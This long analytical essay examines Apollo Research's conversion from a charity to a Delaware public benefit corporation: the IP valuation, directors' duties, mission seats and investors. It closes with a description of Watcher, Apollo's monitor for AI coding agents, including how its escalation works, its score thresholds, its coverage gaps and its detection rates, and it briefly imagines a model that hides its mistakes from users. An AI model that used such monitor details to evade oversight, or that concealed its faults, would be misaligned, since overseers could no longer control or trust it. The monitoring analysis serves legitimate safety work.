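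The name is easier to transfer, because a trademark can change hands like other property. In *Head of Legal*, a job advert that a listings site dates to December 2025, Apollo Research sought its first full-time lawyer, whose duties would include filing patents or trademarks. The lawyer was to start in late spring 2026, so Apollo had no full-time lawyer when it arranged the transfer.

A charity cannot sell its staff, but they can leave and join the company, taking their skills with them. It also cannot sell its reputation separately from its name and the people who earned it. OpenAI would be unlikely to give the same access to a stranger who had bought Apollo's code and logo.

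This is probably the weakest point in the compensation. Donors paid for the years in which the team learned to test for scheming and became known for it, and the company gained that skill and reputation when the team moved. A valuation of intellectual property alone would normally leave out most of this. The seller of a whole business also charges for goodwill, the extra value of a trained team, loyal customers and a good name. On the other hand, employees may leave any charity without paying for what they learned there, and the test suites would have been worth much less to another buyer without the team. Still, a fair price for the code may not cover everything the company gained.

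### Putting a price on it

Apollo hired what it calls "a leading external IP valuation firm" to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, then bought that property at the assessed value. The non-profit's accounts were unlikely to help much with the valuation, because charities usually record research as an expense when they do it. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities listed assets of $19.0 million, all of it cash, money owed to it and prepaid expenses, with no figure for any project's code or data.

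A valuer can base an estimate on the cost of rebuilding the property, the prices paid for similar property, or the income it is expected to bring in. There are few sales of scheming evaluations to compare. The cost of rebuilding them is easier to estimate, but it may differ greatly from what they can earn. For software that a company plans to sell, valuers often estimate what the company would have to pay to license it from someone else.

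Suppose a monitoring tool brings in $1 million in its first year, a fair licence fee is 10% of revenue, and the code is worthless after five years (these figures are invented, not Apollo's). The valuer discounts each year's fee because uncertain future money is worth less than money now. At a discount rate of 20%, the first year's fee of $100,000 is worth $100,000 ÷ 1.2, or about $83,000. The valuer divides the second year's fee by 1.2 twice, and so on. Ignoring tax, the price is the sum of the five results. The valuer would use a higher discount rate for a riskier business.

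| Invented revenue forecast | Price at a 20% discount rate | Price at a 40% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by $1 million a year, to $5 million | $0.79 million | $0.48 million |
| Doubles every year, to $16 million | $1.48 million | $0.82 million |
| Triples every year, to $81 million | $5.37 million | $2.76 million |

The highest price is eleven times the lowest, for the same tool with the same first-year sales. In a market this new, an honest valuer could probably defend most of the figures in the table.

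The valuer usually gets the forecast from the people who will run the business. In this case they were on the buyer's side, and a low forecast would have saved their company money. Founders raising money from investors have an incentive to forecast high, so it would be useful to know whether the valuer used the same forecast that Apollo showed its seed investors, and whether the non-profit had its own adviser. Apollo uses "we" both for whoever hired the valuer and for the buyer.

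Apollo has not disclosed the price, the valuer's name, the valuation method, a list of what it bought, or who approved the sale for the non-profit. Hiring an outside firm is what a careful buyer would do. There is no evidence that the price was unfair, but outsiders cannot check it without these details.

### A fixed price or a share of the company

Apollo mentions a purchase but does not mention the non-profit receiving shares, so the non-profit seems to have been paid a fixed sum that does not depend on whether the company succeeds or fails.

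OpenAI compensated its charity in a different way when it restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new PBC, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI before they let the plan go ahead. Before the terms were settled, critics complained that the business had a bank estimating what it owed the non-profit, while the non-profit, as far as they knew, had no independent valuation. They also doubted that money could make up for weaker charitable control. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter as saying that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a duty that is hard to value in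 money. Unlike Apollo's non-profit, it seems, the OpenAI Foundation will benefit if the company grows, which also gives it a financial reason to want growth.

### Past donors and the remaining money

Apollo says it was as open with philanthropic foundations about a possible change as it had been in its 2023 launch post, but it does not say that it asked for their consent. Luthien went a little further when it made the same change, saying it had contacted all the organisations and individuals that had supported its non-profit about its existing grant funds.

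Donors' rights depend mostly on the terms of their gifts and on whether the charity has spent the money. Someone who paid for a year of research on deception, and got it, normally has no claim on the software that came out of it. A donor may have a claim to money that hasn't been spent. Rethink Priorities says it may have to return a gift if it does not meet the donor's restrictions. It returned $1.7 million to contributors in 2023 and $400,000 in 2024, but does not say which projects the money was for.

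Apollo Research gave no detailed plan for the money left in the non-profit. It said the non-profit would spend the money in line with its mission, for example on building up the field of evaluations, the science of scheming, and governance work on loss of control. The company works on all of these too. A charity can legally pay a company for research that serves its purposes, as long as it pays no more than the work is worth and makes sure the company spends the money on that research. If the non-profit did fund Apollo this way, each grant would create the old conflict of interest again, and somebody independent of the company would need to approve it.

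By November 2026 Apollo Research described itself as a public benefit corporation with a new office in San Francisco, and its About page did not mention the non-profit. There is no later public statement about what happened to the non-profit, and Rethink Priorities' 2025 accounts do not appear to be public. Before issuing its 2024 accounts, the sponsor checked for important events up to 2 August 2025 and reported no sale.

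The price may still be disclosed, because most sizeable American charities file a detailed public tax return each year that must report certain dealings with insiders and any sale of more than a quarter of their net assets. If the sale took place in 2025 and the seller's financial year is the calendar year, the return was due by mid-November 2026 at the latest, although returns often take months to appear online. A sale in January 2026 would be reported in the next return, which can be filed as late as November 2027.

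## What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

Apollo Research's January announcement calls the new company Apollo Research PBC, but does not say which US state's law governs it or what public benefit is named in its charter (the company's founding document). Neither fact appears to be public. Delaware is the most likely state. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure & Mandate* (2025), and so is OpenAI, according to the Grunin Center's *2025-2026 Grunin Tepper Report* (2026). Luthien also chose Delaware. Delaware law is therefore the best available guide to Apollo's duties, though other states' rules differ in places.

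Apollo Research AI Ltd, which sells the monitoring product, is not a PBC, because English law has no such form. If the PBC owns it, the PBC's board can control it by using the PBC's rights as a shareholder.

### A named benefit and three interests

The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. Apollo's stated mission in January, "understanding and addressing extreme risks from frontier AI systems", would qualify.

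The charter's exact wording matters because the directors' duty depends on it and not on the company's website. By November 2026, Apollo Research's About page gave its goal as securing frontier AI systems "across development, deployment, and governance". Almost any security product for AI agents would promote that goal. If the charter names the risk of scheming, the board will find it harder to count a profitable sideline as part of the mission. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on a recent case, recommends precise wording because directors can only balance interests they have identified.

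The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that this also serves the shareholders financially. The statute does not rank the three interests or set a minimum for any of them, so two boards could weigh the same facts very differently and both comply.

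Courts will rarely second-guess a director's decision. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which rules out only absurd decisions. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict, so founders who hold shares can still meet this test as directors.

A director who fails this test may still not owe damages. Delaware law lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for their mistakes, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A PBC director's failure to balance the interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

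### Reports and lawsuits

At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the named benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

Delaware doesn't require a PBC to publish its progress reports, though Project Liberty's *The new trend in tech* says PBCs must publish them regularly. If Apollo set up the PBC around the time of the announcement, its first report is due by about January 2028 and only has to go to shareholders.

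To sue over the balancing duty, shareholders must own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In a company as young as Apollo, probably only the founders, the larger investors and perhaps some early employees can reach 2%. Any of them could sue the board for neglecting the mission, but they would have to pay for a lawsuit that might lower the value of their own shares.

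Nobody else can bring such a case. The statute says that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A TIME article about Anthropic says there is no obvious way for the public to sue over a neglected mission, and quotes a description of the PBC form as "a flexibility, not a mandate". Apollo's move from charity to company removed a safeguard. A state attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's assets, but Delaware's PBC rules give no official a similar role in protecting a company's mission.

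People often confuse PBC status with "B Corp" status, a voluntary certification that B Lab, a private organisation, gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. A company can be a PBC without being certified, and many certified companies are not PBCs. Delaware law does not require a PBC to have outside certification, but a PBC's charter or bylaws may require it. Apollo describes itself only as a PBC.

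### How a company can stop being a PBC

Before 2020, a Delaware company needed a supermajority shareholder vote to become a PBC or to stop being one. Delaware then abolished that requirement and the right of dissenting shareholders to have a court set a fair price for their shares. Now, as with other charter changes, the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter requires more. Investors who disliked a PBC's mission could remove it from the charter with the board's agreement and enough votes, without having to argue about balancing in court.

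A company may give up its benefit corporation status without the public noticing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was once a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI gave up that status but kept calling itself a Nevada benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, most recently in May 2025, before news of the change came out.

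The section of Delaware's statute that used to set the supermajority now only bans mergers between PBCs and non-profit corporations that have no shares. If the Apollo Research AI Foundation is one, a Delaware PBC could not have merged with it. That may be one reason the company bought the intellectual property instead.

### A profitable contract or a damaging finding

Suppose an evaluator has $10 million a year in revenue, and a frontier AI company offers it a contract worth another $4 million a year. The evaluator has just found that the AI company's latest model hides its mistakes from users, and the AI company will not sign if the evaluator publishes this. No earlier agreement requires secrecy, and no law requires disclosure. (The case is invented.)

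Delaware law permits the board either to make the fault public or to sign the contract and report the fault privately to the AI developer. If it went public, the board would record that the corporation was giving up $4 million a year, that users and other developers needed to know about the fault, and that warning them served the benefit in the charter. If it signed, it would record that the developer could fix the model without publicity, and that the money and continued access would support more safety research.

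The directors could lose their protection because of how they decide. A director who also advises the AI company for a fee has a conflict of interest and should not vote. If the board signs without asking its own researchers how dangerous the fault is, it has not informed itself. But if the directors ask, listen and still choose the money, a shareholder who sues will probably lose, as will one who sues because the board chose to publish. The model's users, the evaluator's former donors and a researcher who resigned in protest cannot sue over the balancing unless they own enough shares.

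A conventional company's directors could probably defend publishing as good for business in the long run, but a PBC's directors can openly give up money for the mission. This helps directors who already want to publish, but it doesn't motivate them to do so.

*Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided on 29 July 2026, was the first Delaware ruling on the duties of PBC directors in a sale of control. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education, was short of cash. Two lenders that already held about a quarter of its shares offered new money in return for the right to convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would have raised the lenders' stake to about 85%. A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers and then accepted this one. Other shareholders sued because they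 thought the search had been too limited.

Directors who sell control of a conventional company must try to get the best price reasonably available. The court held that this rule, known as *Revlon*, does not apply to PBC directors, because they must weigh more than price. It dismissed the case. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They complained only about the financial search and did not allege that the committee was uninformed about the mission or the other people affected.

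The same rule that would protect a board for publishing a costly finding protected MPower's board when it handed control to its lenders. Cooley points out that MPower's records did not have to prove that the directors had balanced anything. The court left open whether it might later examine such sales more closely. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes the case law on PBC directors as scarce, although nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade on public markets or plan to.

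### What happened at the large AI companies

The law leaves directors so much discretion that their conduct is better evidence of what the form achieves than the statute is. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, compares the legal structures of three AI companies with what the companies did. The three are useful to compare because they claim similar missions but have different structures.

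| Company | Legal form | Body outside the investors that appoints directors |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a conventional corporation | None |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC, formerly a non-profit and then a "capped-profit" hybrid | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as having five members, none with a financial stake in the company. The trust's right to appoint and remove directors was designed to grow in stages until it covered a majority of the board. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* compares the OpenAI Foundation to the European foundations that control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Those foundations pursue charitable goals while the companies compete for profit.

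Lévesque found that the three companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" when their missions conflict with their finances. She attributes this to the cost of building AI. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company that has to keep raising this much money cannot disappoint its investors for long. In a summary of the study in *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) expects that selling shares to the public will weaken the missions further, but also give campaigners new tools, including shareholder activism and the disclosure duties of listed companies.

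The changes in OpenAI's legal form fit this account, but the events of November 2023 are stronger evidence. That month, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Artificial Intelligence* attributes his reinstatement to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, notes that this took five days and required no change to the formal structure. OpenAI was not yet a PBC. Its board could not keep Altman out, even though it had more formal power over the business than the PBC form alone gives anyone.

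Anthropic is a more mixed case. It reportedly assured people in private that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then later released models that arguably did. But it also sought assurances that the American military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic's stance is hard to describe as simply following the market, though it may also have helped the company with customers and staff.

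Defenders of the form can reply that Lévesque's comparison does not show what OpenAI and Anthropic would have done as conventional companies. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal form from that of founders, customers and competition. The form is also meant to permit sacrifices for the mission, and a company's failure to make them does not prove that the permission is worthless. Murray also reports, in *Stakeholders Incorporated*, the argument that a mission in the charter attracts talent and business partners. Variant thinks the form is too new to dismiss, and recommends separating board control from financial gains. ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* similarly proposes a trust that must vote its shares in the public interest.

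Such additions also carry risks. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry that self-appointed guardians of a mission will override the investors. The only earlier example they found was at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. According to their abstract on LexBlog, the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Governance Intelligence reports their view that Anthropic's investors have a kill switch for its arrangements, while OpenAI's arrangements are harder to undo. A kill switch reduces the danger from bad guardians, but investors could also use it against good ones.

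There is good evidence, including the statute itself, for Lévesque's modest conclusion that corporate structure alone does not make a company put its mission first. The stronger claim that these structures cannot withstand financial pressure is less certain, because the Pentagon dispute is evidence against it and Anthropic's trust is still new.

### How much of this applies to a small evaluator

The modest conclusion also applies to Apollo, because the legal duties behind it are the same for a company of any size. The financial explanation applies only partly, because Apollo does not train frontier models. Even the $100 million that Hobbhahn imagined spending on computing is less than 1% of what Anthropic had raised by September 2025, so Apollo can turn down investors whom a frontier AI company might need.

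But a small evaluator has few customers, and some of them are the companies it tests. In the invented example, the contract would have raised revenue by 40%, so one customer could put as much pressure on the board as a large investor could.

Neglect of the mission would also be harder to see at Apollo than at an AI company. Outsiders can test a risky model after its release and complain about it, but they may never learn of a finding that an evaluator decides not to publish. Lévesque expects public share sales to give campaigners new tools, but these would not help with Apollo because its shares are not publicly traded.

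Apollo could give up some of this discretion in its charter. Delaware law allows the charter to require an annual public statement, assessment against an outside standard, and a larger vote to give up public benefit status. The charter could also treat a director's failure to balance the required interests as a breach of the duty of loyalty. Apollo Research listed "charter and bylaw design" among the duties of the lawyer it was seeking in December 2025, so its leaders evidently considered this work unfinished. It has not announced any of these provisions, and the only protection it has described in detail is two board seats for mission directors.

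## Apollo's mission directors and investors

Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors, who must be independent of both the company and its funders. They have what Apollo Research calls "a special mandate" that lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026, so it had one mission seat from the start, which Daniel Kokotajlo holds. The second will exist only if the board grows to six.

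The mandate probably adds little in law, since any PBC director may already give the public benefit a lot of weight, and Apollo's wording permits mission directors to put the mission first without requiring it. The more important addition is a director whose job and finances should not depend on the company's sales.

### How many votes the mission directors have

The table assumes that each director has one vote, that everybody attends, and that a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass.

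| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Their share of the votes | Allies needed to pass a proposal | Allies needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 1 |

Mission directors never have a majority. Their position is weakest on a board of five, a common size for a start-up that has raised one or two rounds after its seed round. Companies often avoid even-numbered boards because votes can tie, so Apollo might stay at five for years and never fill the second mission seat. If it went from five directors to seven, the mission directors would have two of the seven votes, or 29%.

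On a board of three, Kokotajlo has the deciding vote when the other two directors disagree, but they can outvote him when they agree. A founder and an investor may well disagree about strategy or pay. They are more likely to agree about a large contract that the company badly needs, which is where a mission director would be most useful.

An outvoted director still has some power. If Apollo is a Delaware company, any director can inspect its records for purposes related to the job, so managers would find it hard to hide a suppressed test result from Kokotajlo. A Delaware board also needs every director's consent to act without a meeting, so one director can force the others to meet and discuss a decision by refusing to sign. A director can also have an objection recorded in the minutes, or resign. But directors normally have to keep company business confidential, so one who resigned over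 an unpublished finding might not be free to describe it.

### Who sits on the board

Kokotajlo has resigned on principle before. He worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI. Gizmodo reported that he left in April 2024 after, in his words, "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". According to his biography for National Whistleblower Day, he refused to sign a clause that forbade departing staff from criticising the company. He also signed a letter in which employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI without fear of reprisal.

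He now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI. "AI 2040", which he wrote with many co-authors, proposes policies for delaying superintelligence. In its scenario, the United States and China become highly transparent about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. Given these views, he is likely to take seriously the objection that good monitors make AI more profitable to build.

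OpenAI is one of Apollo's most important research partners, and a company that mainly wanted to please OpenAI probably would not have chosen him. He had advised Apollo since April 2024, so he is not a complete outsider, but he knows its research and has already shown that he is willing to fall out with an AI company in public. He is about as reassuring a choice as Apollo could have made. However, someone else may eventually take his seat, and the next mission director could be much more accommodating.

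In July 2026, Apollo Research's team page listed only Kokotajlo under "Board of Directors". Hobbhahn may well be a director too, since founders who run start-ups usually are, but Apollo has not said so. The page also listed David Duvenaud, Yan-David Erlich and Owain Evans as members of a board of advisors. Such advisors normally have no vote.

### Who could remove a mission director

Under Delaware's default rules, shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove one without giving a reason. If a director resigns, the remaining directors can usually choose the replacement. If Apollo kept these defaults, the two other directors could pick Kokotajlo's successor, and holders of a majority of the voting shares could remove a mission director they found inconvenient.

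Such powers are not unusual in small organisations. Kokotajlo has also served on the three-person board of Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit whose bylaws gave one person the exclusive right to remove directors, with or without cause. Such a power can influence directors even if nobody uses it, because they know it exists.

Apollo could protect its mission directors by taking the power to appoint them away from ordinary shareholders. The directors could choose their own successors, or an outside body could choose them. A separate class of shares whose only right is to elect and remove mission directors, like the one Anthropic created for its trust, would give stronger protection. Later investors could not just outvote that class, because Delaware law generally requires a class's own consent before the company takes away its special rights. The non-profit that sold Apollo its intellectual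 property would have been a natural owner for these shares.

A veto would help even if mission directors stayed in the minority. The charter could require a mission director's consent before the company drops its public benefit status, changes the benefit named in the charter, sells itself, or signs a contract that lets a customer suppress safety findings. Delaware law also allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others. On a board of six with two mission directors, giving each of them two votes would give them four of the eight votes, enough to block any proposal.

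A stubborn or mistaken director could paralyse the company, and investors might pay less for shares if an outsider can stop a sale of the company. A narrow veto avoids much of this. A director who can only stop the company from suppressing safety findings cannot interfere with hiring, prices or product design, so the veto would cost investors little unless they expected to profit from suppressing those findings.

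Apollo has not announced any of these powers. It also has not published who appoints and removes mission directors, how long they serve, whether it pays them in money or shares, or how it defines independence. The definition matters because the same organisations often fund several parts of this small field. It is unclear, for example, whether someone could hold a mission seat while running a charity that receives grants from one of Apollo's investors. Apollo may have settled all this in private documents, but until it publishes them, outsiders can rely only on Kokotajlo's character and one vote in three.

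### Who invested

The investors may have more influence over the seats than the mission directors do, depending on how many shares they bought and on what terms. Those details are not public, and neither is the size of the seed round. Apollo Research said only that the round was "oversubscribed", meaning investors offered more money than it wanted to take. That should have let Apollo turn down investors who disliked the mission seats.

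The venture firm Fifty Years, or 50Y, led the round. It also runs 5050, a programme that helps scientists start companies. One track of the programme is devoted to AI safety, and its mentors include co-founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years*. ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and the track developed around one of its programmes. 50Y therefore has friendly connections with two companies whose models Apollo tests, but there is no public sign that it owns shares in either.

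Two of the other investors specialise in the kind of product Apollo wants to sell. Juniper Ventures invests only in AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe and work as intended. *Juniper Ventures*, a page from the research training programme MATS, lists evaluations, interpretability and the monitoring of running systems among the firm's interests. The page names Goodfire and AIUC (the AI Underwriting Company) as firms that new founders would be joining. Both are on Hobbhahn's list of companies that make AGI safety products.

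The other specialist is SAIF, if the acronym refers to the Safe AI Fund. (The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, has the same initials but is less likely to buy shares.) Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, set up the fund to back products for a future in which AI is powerful and aligned with human interests. Ralston's *Accelerating Safely* says he offers founders weekly office hours and help with finding something customers want. That is useful to researchers who have never sold software, but it could draw the company away from its work on scheming if customers want something that has little to do with it.

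According to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, SAIF usually starts by investing $100,000, though nothing shows that Apollo got the same deal. The fund invests through a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", which gives the investor a right to shares when the company next sells them at a set price. A SAFE normally carries no votes until then. If Apollo raised much of its seed money this way, the founders still hold nearly all the votes, and the investors will gain influence over the board in the next round.

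Macroscopic Ventures is the most unusual investor in the group because it is a non-profit, so unlike a venture fund, it has no investors of its own expecting a profit. It was founded in Switzerland in 2019 and says it makes up to $100 million a year in grants and investments, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, and its aims include reducing the risks of conflict and of AI misuse by malevolent people.

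Macroscopic Ventures is also the only Apollo investor with a documented investment in a frontier AI company. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists Anthropic's first two large funding rounds ($124 million and $580 million) among Macroscopic's "past investments". Macroscopic took part under its original name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. "Past" could mean that it has sold its shares or that it bought them some time ago. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that investors had valued it at $965 billion, so if Macroscopic still holds even 0.01%, its stake would be worth $96.5 million, over three times what it gave away in 2025.

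Such a holding would give one of Apollo's owners a financial reason to prefer mild findings about Anthropic's models. Apollo wrote in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it refuses investments from organisations it evaluates, but this rule does not obviously cover an investor that owns part of such an organisation. There is no evidence that Macroscopic has tried to influence Apollo's work, and its charitable aims would give it reasons to want honest tests. Still, Apollo could easily remove the doubt by asking its larger investors to disclose their stakes in frontier AI companies.

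The remaining investors are more mixed. Common Metal is a general technology investor whose interests range from quantum computing to asteroid mining, according to Superscout, a directory for start-ups. Progress Fund and Ocean Investment also invested, as did three individuals: Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson.

Apollo says its investors understand and support its mission. This is easy to believe of Juniper, SAIF and Macroscopic, given what else they fund. But a venture fund that supports the mission still has to repay its own investors. For example, DNV, which provides assurance for high-risk industries, announced that its venture arm had put money into Juniper's second fund. Funds of this kind typically run for about ten years and earn most of their returns when the companies they invest in are sold or go public, so even patient investors will want Apollo to be worth selling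 one day.

### What venture terms could do to the mission seats

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that founders' ordinary shares lack. One of these rights, a liquidation preference, lets investors take their money back before the founders and staff receive anything if someone buys the company. Investors can therefore be content with a low sale price that leaves everyone else almost nothing. Those who want their money back then have a reason to accept a buyer with no interest in research on AI scheming, and a lone mission director could not stop them.

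Preferred shareholders also tend to have consent rights, which let them block certain decisions, such as changing the charter or the number of board seats. These rights could help the mission if Apollo put the mission seats in its charter, because the founders could not later abolish the seats without the seed investors' agreement. But the same investors could also block a second mission director by refusing to enlarge the board to six, or reject a proposal to give mission directors a veto. Consent rights mostly protect the arrangements that exist when investors buy in, so Apollo has a reason to add any stronger safeguards before it raises more money.

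Each new round also changes who holds the votes. The table illustrates this with hypothetical figures, not Apollo's. Seed investors start with 20% of a company, and each later round sells new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged total, so every existing shareholder's percentage shrinks by a fifth. The table assumes that all shares carry equal votes and that existing shareholders neither buy nor sell shares.

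| After the | Founders and staff | Seed investors | Later investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed round | 80% | 20% | – |
| Second round | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Third round | 51.2% | 12.8% | 36% |
| Fourth round | 41.0% | 10.2% | 48.8% |

Dilution changes who can replace a mission director, but the director still has one vote on the board however many shares exist. In this example, the founders and staff can protect or dismiss a mission director on their own until the fourth round. After that, neither they nor the later investors have a majority, so the seed investors decide the matter with 10.2% of the shares. Choosing seed investors who care about the mission could therefore still help years later, provided they haven't sold their shares by then. One more round would reduce the combined stake of the founders, staff and seed investors to 41%.

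Dilution also affects the right to sue over the mission, which in Delaware requires at least 2% of the shares. An early employee with 3% after the seed round would have 1.92% after the third round, and would need another shareholder to join the suit.

Later investors may be able to end the mission seats before they have a majority. The lead investor in a large round normally asks for a board seat, and could also insist that the mission seats end as a condition of investing. Apollo could refuse if it had several offers, but might have to accept if it were about to run out of money, much as MPower's board accepted its lenders' terms. The mission seats are therefore least safe when Apollo is doing badly, which is also when it would be most tempted to compromise.

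### Changes since January

In January, Apollo said it was still working on additional corporate governance mechanisms. It has not announced any since. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) has a long section on governance, but it covers the team that advises governments on AI policy, not how Apollo governs itself. The update mentions no new director. No post listed on Apollo's blog up to the start of October 2026 has a title about the board or the charter. Apollo's first full-time lawyer was due to start in late spring, so the work may be under way in private.

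## The agent monitoring product

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents. These agents write code, run commands and edit files on a developer's behalf, sometimes for hours without supervision. An agent usually has the same permissions as the engineer who started it, so it can delete a database or publish a password. Watcher checks the agent's actions before they happen and can review whole sessions afterwards.

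The January announcement only invited companies to try early versions of the product, without naming it. Apollo Research first called it Watcher on 17 February 2026 in *Apollo x Tailscale*, which offered early access and announced a partnership with the networking company Tailscale. Tailscale's Aperture gateway collects the logs of a company's agents, and Watcher analyses them. By about August anyone could install Watcher for free, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*.

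### What happens to an agent's action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy up a project, and the agent tries to delete a folder. Claude Code pauses while Watcher checks the command. Fixed rules instantly decide easy cases, such as reading a file. In other cases, a cheap, fast model scores the action from 1 to 10. This model can approve an action but not refuse it, and it passes doubtful actions to a stronger model for a final score.

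According to Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*, Watcher allows an agent's action, denies it, or leaves the decision to the developer through a permission prompt. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If Watcher has denied two actions in a row, it refers the next one it would deny to the developer, because the agent is probably stuck. Watcher checks every Claude Code action before it runs, but it checks actions by OpenAI's Codex only when Codex asks for permission.

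The scores measure how far the user has lost control of the agent or its surroundings. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, from about late summer 2026, gives examples for each level. By default, Watcher acts on scores of 6 and above.

| Score | Examples | Apollo's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Editing a file, running a test | Never block |
| 4–6 | Reading a password file that the task does not require | Block under strict settings |
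| 7–8 | Overwriting colleagues' shared work, starting a second agent without monitoring | Block even under permissive settings |
| 9–10 | Exposing passwords, destroying a live database, sending money | Always block |

The customer's security team works from a web dashboard that shows each session's record, scores and explanations. Watcher can also send the team a Slack message with the problem, the user, the agent and a link to the session. Somebody on the team then has to decide whether to change a rule, talk to the developer or ignore the problem.

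### The arithmetic of false alarms

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At one minute per alert, staff would need nearly 17 hours a day to review them all.

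| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Perfect detection would add only one true alert a day, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 900 false ones. A developer who gets too many false alarms may also stop reading alerts or find a way to switch the monitor off. Apollo cites a 2025 figure from the security company Snyk that 80% of developers bypass their organisation's security policies for AI code.

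Watcher does better than the 1% in the example. Apollo Research reports that it blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in everyday use. In Apollo's own traffic, the fixed rules decide 55% of actions, and the cheap model passes about 6% of all actions to the stronger model. Out of 100,000 actions, then, about 6,000 would reach the stronger model and Watcher would block fewer than 100. That number is manageable, but Apollo doesn't say how many of the blocked actions were harmful. If only 10 were harmful, as in the example, up to nine in ten blocks could be mistakes.

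Apollo also inserted failures into real sessions and tested Watcher on 1,965 actions from them. Watcher caught 92.9% of the cases with a severity of 8–10 and blocked none of those at 1–3. The second result is limited evidence because the test was small. As a rule of thumb, if a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Even if all 1,965 actions had been harmless, the false-alarm rate could have been 0.15%, or about 150 false alarms a day in the example.

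These headline figures also leave out severities 4–7, where developers are most likely to disagree with the monitor. Apollo chose Watcher's settings to do well on its own evaluations, so the results are probably somewhat better than a new customer would see.

### Price and data

Apollo Research wants security leaders to set the fixed limits and engineers to adjust everything else. The basic version is free, and larger companies have to book a call. Apollo shows its fees only inside a customer's account.

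Watcher also costs money to run because it uses models to check the agents. Apollo estimates that this adds 3–5% to the cost of the agents and 6–8% to the time they take. A company that spends $100,000 a month on agents would spend another $3,000–5,000 on checking them, plus any fee to Apollo. A "Lite" setting adds 1–3% to the cost but catches 88.4% of the most severe cases.

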